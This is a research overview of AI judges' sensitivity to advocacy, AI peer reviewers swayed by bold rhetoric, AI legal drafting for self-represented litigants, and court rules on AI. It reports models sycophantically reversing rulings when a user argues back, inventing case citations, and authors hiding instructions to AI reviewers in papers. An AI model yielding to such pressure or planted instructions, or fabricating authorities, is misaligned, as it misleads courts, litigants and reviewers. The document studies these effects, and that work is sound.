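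Some conference reviewers already have chatbots write their reviews, and some insurers use software to screen claims. Posner and Saran (2026) note in *Judge AI* that some judges and arbitrators use off-the-shelf AI models.

### Twenty AI judges and fifteen split appeals

Suttle and Lillis tested how far an AI judge's ruling depends on who argued the case. They used 15 appeals, five each from the US, England and Wales, and Ireland, in which at least one human judge had dissented. Because senior judges had disagreed, the questions were probably hard, and there was no agreed answer to mark the models against.

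OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, each writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. An AI judge then read the facts, the central legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. Some of the 20 judges were the same model with more or less time to reason. Each advocate's side in each matchup was random, so the merits should even out, and an advocate that wins much more than half the time must be winning because of its arguments.

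For any two advocates, the judge's persuadability is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the number of times each advocate won and n is the number of times they met. If one wins 75 times out of 100, persuadability is (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25. A score of 0 means that the choice of advocate made no difference overall, and 0.5 means that the same advocate always won. Adding the score to 50% gives the stronger advocate's win rate.

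Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the stronger advocate won 58% to about 70% of the time. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 63% to just over 90% of the time.

These scores slightly overstate the effect, because the formula counts any gap between two advocates as persuasion, even one that arose by chance. Each average score is based on about 100 meetings per pair, and a judge who decided that many by coin toss would score about 0.04. The lowest average is about twice that score, and the highest about five times.

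No human judges did the same task, so nobody knows whether the models are easier to persuade than people. All the main models in the experiment also now have successors. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before the research was finished, so Suttle and Lillis used Gemini 3.1 Pro for some later tests. Larger models were often harder to persuade than smaller ones from the same company, though there were several exceptions, so the newest models may be harder still to persuade.

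### Better law or better prose?

GPT-5.1 may have won because it made better legal points or because it wrote better prose. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate the two explanations by giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If GPT-4o had been losing because it missed good points, the summary should have helped it catch up. Persuadability did fall for 14 of the 20 judges, but the drop was not statistically significant for any of them.

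They then had two advocates each argue against itself before four judges, with the summary on one side only. The side with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge. The weaker advocate, GPT-4o, gained more from the summary, winning 56% to 68% of the time with it, compared with 51% to 59% for GPT-5.1. So substance has some effect, though a small one. Eight wins out of eight would be unlikely by chance if the results were independent, but they probably weren't, because the four judges seem to have read the same sets of arguments.

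Another test compared American and Irish cases. Models are stronger on American law than on Irish law, so an AI judge should be better at recognising a good legal point in an American case. If content drives persuasion, the judges should therefore be easier to persuade in the American cases, and they were in 34 of 40 comparisons. This is weak evidence, because one could just as easily have predicted that a judge that was weak on Irish law would rely more on the advocates. With only five cases from each country, the difference could also come from the particular cases used.

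Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the argument in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. Something in its arguments seems to have counted against it with the AI judges but not with the graduates. However, the graduates are an unreliable benchmark, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, and chance alone would produce about 90 agreements.

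The models also differed in how they responded to the number of points in an argument. One small Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, sided with the advocate who made more points 59% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only 43% to 45% of the time. Padding a brief with extra points might help with one AI judge and hurt with another, and the person filing it may not know which model will read it.

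### Two ways to be hard to persuade

A judge can score low on persuadability because it reaches its own answer and sticks to it, or because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one and more or less guesses, in which case both advocates win about half the time.

GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, had the lowest average score of the 20 judges when set to do minimal reasoning. This is weak evidence of independence, because when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, its ruling changed in 58% of cases, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

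The order of the arguments mattered less for the large models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose rulings changed in 11% to 18% of cases. Some of those changes may have been random. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gave its usual answer 92% of the time when asked the same question repeatedly without any arguments, so two runs of an identical prompt could disagree in up to about 15% of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). A litigant who loses because of random variation or because the other side's argument came first has a fair complaint either way.

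In a further test, only one side had an advocate. The judge first decided the case on the facts alone. It then started afresh with the same facts and an argument from GPT-5.1 for the side that had just lost.

| Judge | Average persuadability | Ruling changed when the order was swapped | Ruling changed after a one-sided argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.10 | 18% | 11% |
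| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.12 | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.20 | 26% | 93% |

Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 nano are nearly the same in the first column but differ in the others. After reading a good argument for the other side, Claude Sonnet usually kept its first ruling, while GPT-5 nano usually changed its ruling. When two advocates argued opposite sides, GPT-5 nano's ruling was close to a guess.

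This is a practical problem because the weaker AI judges are often the more convenient ones to use. Suttle and Lillis expect that offices handling legal decisions will tend to prefer open models for reasons such as security, and every open model they tested changed its ruling in at least 72% of cases after a one-sided argument. Complaints and grant applications also resemble the one-sided test much more than lawsuits do.

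Even a large model can be easy to persuade in conversation. In another version of the one-sided test, the judge received its earlier ruling, followed by a user message arguing the opposite. Claude Sonnet then changed its ruling 55% of the time instead of 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. GPT-5.1 changed its ruling slightly less often, 11% of the time instead of 17%. An office that lets people argue with a chatbot's draft decision might therefore get quite different results from one that gives the chatbot both sides' arguments at once.

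### When the law gives an answer

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction. They also varied the defendant, who either regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation or ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. His attitude was supposed to be legally irrelevant.

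The human judges upheld the conviction more often when the defendant was unsympathetic, while the precedent had no clear effect on them. GPT-4o followed the precedent, and whether the defendant was sympathetic had no clear effect on its decisions. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with 40% of the judges. Law students in another version of the experiment behaved more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

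The groups of judges were very small, and the judges could lawfully decline to follow the precedent. GPT-4o also couldn't take in all the documents at once, so it worked from its own summaries of the longest ones. OpenAI has long since replaced that model.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated the exercise with GPT-5 and a more ordinary dispute. A woman was badly hurt in a car accident while her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. The judge only had to decide which state's law applied. A Wyoming court had to use the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court had to use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Posner and Saran took to mean the state where both friends lived.

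GPT-5 gave the intended answer in all 200 runs. In the original experiment, 61 federal judges gave it 52% of the time. Sympathy had no clear effect on the judges or GPT-5 this time, so the evidence that models ignore sympathy better than judges do comes only from the war crimes case.

The judges' 52% is probably better than it looks. South Dakota's test leaves room for judgment, and Posner and Saran doubt that it allows only one answer. If the four versions of the case in each state are weighted equally, the judges gave the intended answer about 77% of the time under Wyoming's clear rule and about 45% of the time under South Dakota's test. They also had only 50 minutes.

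Many of the judges seem to have avoided the cap. Only 31% applied it, although applying it was the intended answer in 46% of their cases. A judge who thinks that a disfigured accident victim should get full compensation may use whatever discretion the law allows to reach that result. GPT-5 never used discretion in this way. Posner and Saran leave open whether that makes it a better judge, because some legal scholars think that judges should soften a rule when it would produce an injustice.

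The results also depend on the model. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's 100% and GPT-4o got 90%, but GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout got 50%. The newest models in the test did best, so current models, including GPT-5's several successors, probably wouldn't do much worse on this case.

### How both results can be true

A model can follow the law perfectly in one experiment and be swayed by the choice of advocate in another. The simplest explanation is that the questions were different. In the car accident case, a careful reader can usually work out an answer from the documents. Suttle and Lillis chose their appeals because careful readers had disagreed about them. When the law supports both sides about equally well, the decision has to depend on something else, and the arguments are an obvious candidate.

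The experiments also differed in what they varied. Posner and Saran varied the law, the facts and how likeable the parties were, but never gave one side a much better advocate. Suttle and Lillis varied the advocate and kept the case the same. A judge could easily ignore that a defendant deals drugs and still be impressed by a well-made argument about what a statute means.

The materials differed as well. GPT-5 had the full text of the cases and statutes that the parties cited, so it could check what the briefs said about them. Suttle and Lillis's judges had a short statement of the facts, two 300-word arguments and whatever law they remembered, so they depended more on the advocates.

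The overall effect of advocacy would then depend on how many cases are hard. Suppose that 80% of an AI judge's cases have a clear answer, which it reaches whoever argues them, and that the stronger advocate wins 70% of the rest. If the clear cases favour each side equally often, the stronger advocate will win

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%

of all cases. A study of the whole caseload would therefore find only a small effect.

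Researchers could test this explanation by giving one side in the car accident case a brief from a strong model and the other side a brief from a weak one. If the explanation is right, the quality of the briefs should hardly matter in Wyoming and might matter somewhat in South Dakota.

### The same paper with bolder claims

Researchers have run much larger experiments in peer review on how AI readers respond to writing. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, ranging from very weak to very strong. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper many times, with instructions to keep the methods, numbers and findings the same. Most rewrites changed one feature of the writing in one direction, such as making the claims of novelty bolder or more cautious. Five AI reviewers then scored the 4,200 manuscripts, including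 the originals, on ICLR's scale, which goes up to 10.

| What the rewrite changed | Average effect of more | Average effect of less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Boldness of the claims to novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Signposting of the paper's contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formality of the technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
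| Complexity of the vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The reviewers responded mainly to how strongly the paper stated its case, and fancier prose made almost no difference. The two versions of the results, one stressing favourable comparisons and one playing them down, differed by 13 percentage points in their chance of scoring 6 or more, meaning at least a weak recommendation to accept.

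Some of this may go beyond presentation. The rewriting models could change captions, tables and the interpretation of results, and the automatic checks covered things like citations, equations and code, not the meaning of every sentence. Changing "this method does X" to "this is the first method to do X" would also add a factual claim.

Low scores tended to rise after a rewrite and high scores tended to fall. This is more likely to be regression to the mean than a sign that rewriting helps weak papers. An AI reviewer's score is partly random, so a paper that happened to get a very low score will usually do better on a second reading, regardless of any changes to the text. Very low scores often rose even after rewrites that made the claims more cautious.

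Telling the reviewers to ignore style didn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stricter prompt, in which they required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the gap between bold and cautious versions did not consistently shrink, and it grew for the emphasis on favourable results.

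AI reviewers seem to penalize cautious wording more consistently than they reward confident wording. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on 504 ICLR papers, and all six gave lower scores to versions with less confident wording than to the originals. More confident versions scored higher than the originals with GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemma 3, lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and about the same with the other two. If a conference used AI reviewers, an honest author who wrote "our results suggest" could lose out to one who wrote "our results show".

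An author who doesn't know which features matter can ask a model for a better paper. Baumann and colleagues tried roughly this in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, giving a model the source text and an AI review of each of 60 ICLR papers and having it rewrite them. The rewrites scored 0.45 points higher on average and cost about 25 cents each. They contained more words like "robust" and "consistent", but also more hedges such as "may" and "suggests", so bolder wording can't fully explain the higher scores. A few changes were more substantial, and most of those were interpretations that the experiments didn't support.

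Li and colleagues found a smaller gain, about 0.2 points, when they asked for all six features at once. Almost all of it came from papers that Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote, which gained 0.38 points, while those that GPT-5.5 rewrote gained 0.03. Showing the rewriting model a review of its draft helped no more than having it rewrite the paper a second time without one.

At a real conference, the effect on a paper's average would be modest as long as people write most of the reviews. If one of four reviews comes from an AI and a rewrite raises its score by 0.45 points, the average rises by only about 0.11. If AI wrote all four, the average would rise by the full 0.45. (Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid.)

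None of these experiments had human reviewers read the rewritten papers, though people may well respond to the same things. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) analysed 150,634 ICLR reviews and compared reviewers of the same paper. In 2024 and 2025, a reviewer who scored the paper's presentation one point higher than another reviewer did also rated it about 0.2 standard deviations higher overall, even when both gave it the same scores for soundness and contribution. But a reviewer who likes a paper may score everything generously, so the writing may not have caused the higher rating.

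### Do AI reviewers favour AI-written papers?

In real peer review, AI-assisted reviews seem at first to favour AI-assisted papers. Sharma, Joachims and Dean's *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* examined more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences, and classed a text as AI-assisted if the mixture method estimated that a model wrote more than 15% of it. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher.

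Controlling for paper quality removed the apparent favouritism towards AI-assisted papers. AI-assisted reviews gave weak papers higher scores whoever wrote them, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. For example, if AI-assisted reviews add one point to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones, and 25% of human-written papers and 60% of AI-assisted papers are weak, the average bonus will be 0.25 points for the human-written papers and 0.60 for the AI-assisted ones, even though the reviewers don't favour AI writing.

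These results don't contradict the rewriting experiments. A reviewer can be indifferent to whether AI wrote a paper and still score bolder claims higher. Most of the real reviews also date from when people used GPT-4o and similar models, and most involved a person.

Human involvement seems to matter quite a lot. When Sharma and colleagues had models write whole reviews, the ratings were so close together that they hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers who used AI rated weak papers much less leniently than the models alone did. Someone who submits a weak paper therefore has more to gain from a reviewer who has AI write the whole review than from one who uses a chatbot to tidy up the comments.

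Area chairs use AI as well. Among papers with the same reviewer scores, they were more likely to recommend acceptance when AI had helped write their summary. But summaries written entirely by AI tended to be harsher, which suggests that the area chairs were not simply copying the model's decision.

### AI reviews beside human ones

Baumann and colleagues found that human review scores predicted acceptance at ICLR 2026 better than scores from AI-written reviews did. Among papers with both kinds of review, the average human score had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the average AI score. Part of that gap may arise because papers had about four reviews each, so the human average will usually have combined two or three scores, while the AI average was often a single score. Area chairs may also have ignored reviews that looked AI-written.

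AI reviewers' mistakes are more alike than human reviewers' mistakes. In a simulation with 60 papers, AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Four people's errors partly cancel out because people often misjudge a paper in different ways, but four copies of one model can all make the same mistake. An author who learns what raises one copy's score also knows what raises the others'.

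AI systems may still be useful as advisers. The AAAI conference supplied an AI review alongside the human ones in 2026, and survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. In an ICLR experiment in 2025, an AI tool commented on reviewers' drafts, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments changed their reviews.

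NeurIPS is running a better test. It has randomly assigned volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with a chatbot they can use as they like, or with a more structured AI tool. Area chairs then judge the reviews without knowing which group they came from. This should show whether AI helps people write better reviews. To test whether AI also makes reviewers easier to sway, the organisers could give some reviewers in each group a more boldly written version of the same paper.

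## Who gains from AI drafting, and who falls further behind?

AI drafting probably helps people without lawyers most when they face no opponent with a lawyer. Against a company that is often in court, cheaper drafting removes only one of the company's advantages. Rules on confidential evidence are also starting to let such companies use their AI tools on material that can't be put into a free chatbot.

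AI drafting could plausibly narrow or widen the gap in results between people with and without lawyers. It may narrow the gap because a chatbot adds little to a good lawyer's work and a lot to the work of someone who has never written a legal letter. If so, weak writers should improve most. But it may widen the gap because richer parties can buy better tools, give them private records to search and pay staff to check the output. In that case, the gap should grow even if everyone's letters start to look equally good.

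### What experience buys

In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter argued that the "haves" tend to come out ahead in court partly because of money, but more because of experience. Most people go to court once or twice in their lives, while insurers, debt collectors and large landlords go regularly.

A landlord with 500 flats wrote the lease, so it chose the clauses the court will apply. It knows which records to keep and how the local judge treats late repairs. It can survive losing any one case, so it can aim for the best average result over hundreds. It can also settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight the ones that might set a good one. A tenant who wants her $400 deposit back gains nothing from a good precedent and may need the money this month.

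A chatbot reduces the cost of preparing documents, and it can tell the tenant about deadlines and common defences, which partly makes up for her lack of experience. But it has no record of how this landlord settled its last fifty disputes, and it can't supply photographs she never took or help her wait a year for a hearing. It could help either side in test cases, because if more tenants sue, the landlord has more claims to settle but also more cases to choose from when it wants a precedent.

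*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) collects 153 accounts from Reddit of people using AI for legal problems and links the pattern of results to Galanter's argument.

| Opponent | Accounts | Share describing a good outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person without a lawyer | 18 | 50.0% |
| Company or institution | 68 | 45.6% |
| The state | 16 | 31.3% |
| Person with a lawyer | 31 | 25.8% |

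People post about their victories, and good outcomes outnumbered bad ones by about 20 to 1, so the percentages are much too rosy. The groups are also so small that chance could explain the gap between the first and last rows. Still, people did almost as well against companies as against other individuals without lawyers, while Galanter would probably expect companies to be harder to beat. But many of these disputes never reached a judge, and a company can decide that a small claim isn't worth fighting. One user's landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a letter that read like a lawyer's.

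### Small claims become worth bringing

A model by Zhang and colleagues helps show who gains from cheaper documents. Someone with a claim worth v can hire a lawyer, sue alone or drop the matter. Suing alone is the best choice when

d/π₁ < v < (p − d)/(π₂ − π₁),

where d is the cost of her own drafting effort, p is the lawyer's price, and π₁ and π₂ are her chances of winning without and with the lawyer.

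Suppose a litigant can hire a lawyer for $5,000, which raises her chance of winning from 20% to 60%, or draft the papers herself with $1,000 worth of effort. She will sue alone over claims worth between $5,000 and $10,000. If AI cuts the effort to $200, the range becomes $1,000 to $12,000. A person with a $3,000 claim, who would have dropped it before, would now come out $400 ahead on average by suing alone.

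People with small claims therefore gain, but they still win only a third as often as people with lawyers. Someone with a $100,000 claim will still hire a lawyer. The people most at risk are those with claims of $10,000 to $12,000, who now go without a lawyer. That choice is sensible if they know their chances, but they could end up worse off if a chatbot makes them overconfident.

### Do weaker lawyers improve most?

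Nearly all the trials of AI legal help have used law students. In the first, which Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz describe in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 60 students each did four writing tasks, such as drafting a contract or a memo for a client, with or without GPT-4. The AI made them much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality did improve, the weakest students gained most.

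Newer models raised quality more clearly. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a general reasoning model, and Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up sources before it answers. The 127 students came from two law schools (LawNext, *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve*, 2025). Each did two tasks with each tool and two without AI (Law360, *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*), and the graders didn't know which were which.

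Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. The tools did especially well at writing persuasive letters and analysing complaints, which are close to what a self-represented litigant needs. Law Quadrangle (2025) reports that quality improved considerably in four tasks, mostly litigation tasks, but did not improve for the contract.

A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota comes closer to separating substance from polish. About 100 students summarised the law from a set of materials, applied it to a client's problem and revised a memo. According to the blog Midwest Frontier AI, one group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start and the other used it only as a final editor. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI use improved overall performance by nearly 60%. If both groups had AI editing at the end, most of that gain presumably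 came from a better grasp of the law. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, gives the same explanation.

A tenant may not know what to ask a language model. Law students know what a motion is and can often tell when an answer looks wrong, but in Chen and Bao's *Training for Technology* (2026), access alone did not improve even their grades. The 164 students took an exam that required them to spot the legal issues in a set of facts. Some had no AI, some could use a language model if they wished, and some could use it after about ten minutes of training. Compared with untrained access, training raised the share who used the model from 26% to 41% and raised grades by 0.27 points, about a third of a letter grade.

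Chen and Bao think the training worked mainly by persuading more students to use AI, though their estimates are imprecise. If that were the whole explanation, each extra user would have gained about 1.8 grade points (0.27/0.15), which is hard to believe. The training probably helped some existing users too, or the true effect is smaller.

Support also seemed to matter in a field study of American legal-aid staff by Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim, published in 2024. They gave 91 people paid AI tools for two months and offered some of them, chosen at random, extra help using the tools. About 90% of participants said they had become more productive, and those with extra help reported better results. The study relied on these self-reports and did not measure whether clients won more often.

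These trials give moderate evidence that AI drafting narrows gaps in document quality. They give much weaker evidence that a free chatbot is enough to do so, because a firm can train its staff, while a person suing alone has to learn to use the tool during a dispute.

### Free chatbots and professional systems

Ordinary AI subscriptions perform more like professional legal systems than the difference in price would lead people to expect. At the time of the Schwarcz trial, anyone with a paid ChatGPT account could use o1-preview. An earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reported that o1-preview raised productivity by 34% to 140%, compared with 38% to 115% for Vincent AI, a specialized legal tool. Newer general models are far more capable than o1-preview, so a person suing without a lawyer may now have a better drafting assistant than large law firms had in 2024.

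The clearer difference was in accuracy, with Vincent AI inventing less than o1-preview and about as little as students working without AI. Professional systems can search licensed collections of cases and commentary, and they usually show whether a later court has overruled a case. A free chatbot may be able to find a published opinion by searching the web, but free sources make it harder to confirm that the opinion is still good law.

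Professional legal research tools still need checking. When Stanford researchers tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024, the tools gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time, though the products have changed since. A law firm can have a junior lawyer look up every citation. In the Reddit accounts, only 17.3% of users mentioned checking the AI's advice independently, and some of them did so by asking a second chatbot, which may make the same mistake.

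Professional products can also include features that chatbots lack. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students examined legal complaints with AI highlighting, one-sentence AI summaries, both or neither. Highlighting cut their time by 30% without reducing quality, while summaries alone made no difference. Consumer chatbots did not readily offer such highlighting at the time. Two of the researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which was already using the model commercially.

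Large firms took up AI sooner than small ones. In the American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey, 46% of lawyers at firms with 100 or more lawyers reported using AI tools, compared with 18% of those practising alone. But Zhang and colleagues found that firms with lower revenue per lawyer report stronger AI integration. Their explanation is that cheaper firms use AI to compete for work, while clients with a lot at stake often restrict it.

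AI hasn't made the top firms cheaper. The largest US firms' revenue grew by 13% in 2025 while their billable hours barely rose, so their clients paid considerably more per hour. Demand grew faster at lower-priced firms. People who can afford a lower-priced lawyer may therefore get better and perhaps cheaper help, while those who can't afford any lawyer rely on ordinary chatbots. ChatGPT appeared in 90% of the Reddit accounts.

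### When the other side never replies

Debt collectors and large landlords can use AI too, and they often sue people who don't defend themselves. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that courts had resolved more than 70% of debt collection lawsuits over the previous decade with default judgments, which collectors win when the defendant doesn't respond.

Debt collectors have long filed near-identical complaints from templates, so AI saves them less per document than it saves a tenant. But AI could still make smaller debts worth suing over. If a case costs a collector $200 and the collector recovers an average of 30 cents per dollar sued for, suing is profitable for debts above about $667. If automation cuts the cost to $150, that threshold falls to $500. Court fees limit how far it can fall.

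The defendant has more to gain, because in Tullock's contest a party that writes nothing has no chance of winning, however strong its case is. Filing even a short reply therefore helps more than any later improvement to it. A chatbot can explain the summons and draft an answer that requires the collector to prove that it owns the debt and that the amount is right. But it doesn't help the many people who never use one because they didn't see the summons or assume they have no defence. Some people with these problems do use chatbots, since a third of the Reddit accounts involved debt, consumer or financial problems. If chatbots were reducing defaults substantially, the share of debt cases with an answer on file should be rising, which state courts could check from their own records.

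Companies also face extra costs. In *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, Colbert, who worked at a Minneapolis defence firm, describes AI-assisted filings that looked professional enough to need a full response but were so flawed that the response took a long time to write. The firm had to answer every claim and check every citation. This is one person's experience from the defence side. A large company can absorb the expense more easily than a small landlord or a former spouse, so AI can also disadvantage people of modest means when someone sues them.

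### Can the opponent read the chat?

A litigant who asks a chatbot about the weak points in her case creates a record that her opponent would want to see. In 2026, American courts began to rule on whether opponents can obtain such records. The relevant protections are attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, and the work-product doctrine, which covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit, such as notes on strategy.

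The best-known ruling, *United States v. Heppner* (2026), went against the chatbot user. Prosecutors had seized about 31 documents recording an executive's conversations with Claude about his defence to fraud charges. His lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude. Judge Jed Rakoff of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't cover the conversations, because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on them and disclose them to others. He also refused work-product protection, because the lawyers hadn't requested the documents, which didn't reflect their strategy.

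People representing themselves in civil cases have done better. A week before Rakoff published his reasons, a federal court in Michigan protected a self-represented plaintiff's use of ChatGPT from disclosure in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* quotes the court's reasoning that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so typing material into one doesn't amount to showing the material to an adversary. New York's Supreme Court, Nassau County, reached a similar result in *Assini v Hayward* (2026), where the plaintiffs had subpoenaed an AI company for a self-represented defendant's prompts. Mondaq's *US Courts Find Privilege Applies to Use of Public AI Tools* suggests that self-represented litigants may be getting more protection than people with lawyers.

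That gap may not last. The day before *Assini*, a Texas court protected the ChatGPT conversations of a businessman whose company had lawyers, although it ordered the company to disclose which case materials he had shared with the chatbot. All these decisions come from trial courts. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) warns that consumer tools with default data-sharing settings offer the weakest basis for claiming confidentiality. A company's lawyers can choose a tool with a confidentiality contract and tell employees to use only that, while someone without a lawyer may not learn about the problem until they receive a subpoena.

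The heavier burden on people without lawyers comes from restrictions on what they may give a chatbot. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), an employment case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, Judge Braswell held that the work-product rule can protect a self-represented plaintiff's AI conversations. But she barred both sides from putting confidential documents into any AI system unless its provider had agreed by contract not to train on them, to limit disclosure and to delete them on request. She acknowledged that this ruled out most, if not all, free and cheap tools and would disadvantage people without lawyers. They can still use a chatbot for legal research or to draft arguments that don't rely on the confidential documents.

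This matters a great deal if the company hands over 10,000 pages of emails. Its lawyers can search them with an approved system, while the employee has to read them herself. AI has made it easier for her to find the law, but the restriction limits its use on the evidence, where the company already had an advantage.

A litigant can also breach such an order without uploading a file, by giving an AI agent access to a folder. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes the case of Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against a trademark claim by Airbnb. He kept Airbnb's confidential files on his own hard drive and gave OpenAI's Codex access to the folder. The court ruled on 2 December that this counted as submitting the files to AI. It barred him from using AI on them and ordered him to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing the sanctions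 motion, but refused to ban him from using AI in the rest of the case.

The court's order had required him, among other safeguards, to certify beforehand that he could delete the files from the tool. He said he couldn't vouch for the provider's backup systems. A law firm can negotiate a contract that covers backups, but an individual customer rarely can.

Courts can restrict live help too. Charlotin's *AI Privilege* lists a case against Delta Air Lines in which a self-represented plaintiff had ChatGPT open while the airline's lawyers questioned her under oath. The court told her that she couldn't get help with her answers from ChatGPT or from another person. A lawyer couldn't have supplied her answers either, but could have sat beside her and objected to improper questions.

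### Writing in a second language

People who struggle with written English should be among those who gain the most from AI drafting. They can explain a problem in their own language and get back a clear English letter, where before they needed a translator or a friend's help. If Shin and colleagues are right to suspect negative selection among bank complainants, AI was also reaching people who would otherwise have done worse than average.

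Non-native English speakers also run a greater risk of being falsely suspected of using AI. In 2023 Weixin Liang, James Zou and others at Stanford ran seven AI detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of them, but almost none of a set of essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors of the time looked for predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native speakers' essays, the share flagged fell to about 12%, so using AI could help an honest writer avoid suspicion.

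The tests on older court complaints suggest that some newer detectors raise far fewer false alarms. But a low overall rate can hide a higher one among second-language writers, so an office should test its detector on their writing before relying on it. Human readers may make the same mistake if they take formal phrases taught in English classes as signs of a chatbot. If an office that suspects AI use asks for the complaint again "in your own words", a fluent writer can redo it in half an hour, but someone who relied on AI may have no other way to complain in English.

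### Which hypothesis fits which venue?

The idea that AI drafting narrows the gap between the two sides fits complaints to companies best. A bank, for example, already had the account records and trained staff, while the customer mainly lacked a clear letter. The bank also gains little from using AI to argue its side, because it makes the decision itself. First appeals against insurers are similar when the patient's problem is a missing document or not knowing where to write. But if the insurer can predict which patients will give up, its data and its ability to wait become more valuable, and the gap could widen for those patients.

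In court, AI drafting is most likely to narrow the gap between the sides in small disputes between two people without lawyers. When only one side has a lawyer, AI can help the other bring or answer a case, but equal access to cheap drafting doesn't by itself improve that side's odds, and restrictions on putting confidential evidence into AI tools favour the side with the better contract with its AI provider. In debt cases, AI could help either side. If defendants keep defaulting, cheaper filing can only help the collector, but even a modest rise in replies could matter more than the collector's savings.

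AI drafting should help grant applicants and authors who work in a second language write better prose, but because the number of awards is fixed, some of the applicants' success will come at other people's expense. A well-funded laboratory still has more preliminary data and a grants office that knows what panels like. Peer review may widen the gap if rebuttals come to depend on new experiments, because even if two authors use the same AI agent, only one may have the computing power to run the experiments it proposes before the deadline.

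## What must be disclosed or verified, and do the rules work?

Rules that require people to disclose their use of AI seem to work badly, because hardly anyone complies and readers tend to mark down those who do. Rules that require people to check their submissions are easier to enforce, because anyone can look up a citation without knowing whether AI wrote the text. But nobody has yet shown that either kind of rule reduces errors.

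### Invented citations

Courts adopted most of their AI rules in response to invented citations. In 2023 two New York lawyers suing the airline Avianca filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them $5,000. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes his explanation that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" A language model can invent a case with a plausible name, court and year, and the opposing lawyer and the judge then have to search for it before they can be sure it doesn't exist.

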